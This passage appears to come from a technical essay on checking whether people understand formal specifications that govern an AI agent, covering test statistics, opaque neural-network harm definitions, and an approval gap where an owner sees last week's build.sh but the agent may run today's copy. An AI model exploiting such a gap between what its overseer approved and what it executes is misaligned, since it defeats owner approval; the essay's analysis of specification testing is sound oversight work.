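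A perfect score on a short test is limited evidence. A reader who misjudges one run in ten would still get 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. To reach similar confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the reader would need about 300 correct answers in a row. At 20 seconds each, these would take 100 minutes, which seems reasonable for a specification that protects something important. The result applies only to runs like those in the test.

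The test would also expose specifications that nobody understands. If a specification uses a neural network to determine what counts as harm, the answers come from running the network. Readers would have to guess what the network has learned, and they would probably do badly on borderline cases. Their approval of the one-line formal text would then be weak evidence that it says what was intended.

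Some questions should describe events in the world instead of entries in a log. For example, if the approval page shows the owner last week's copy of build.sh but the log records the fingerprint of today's copy, does Version 6 let the agent run today's copy? It does, but a tool can't check that answer until someone who knows how the software records events has translated these events into a log.
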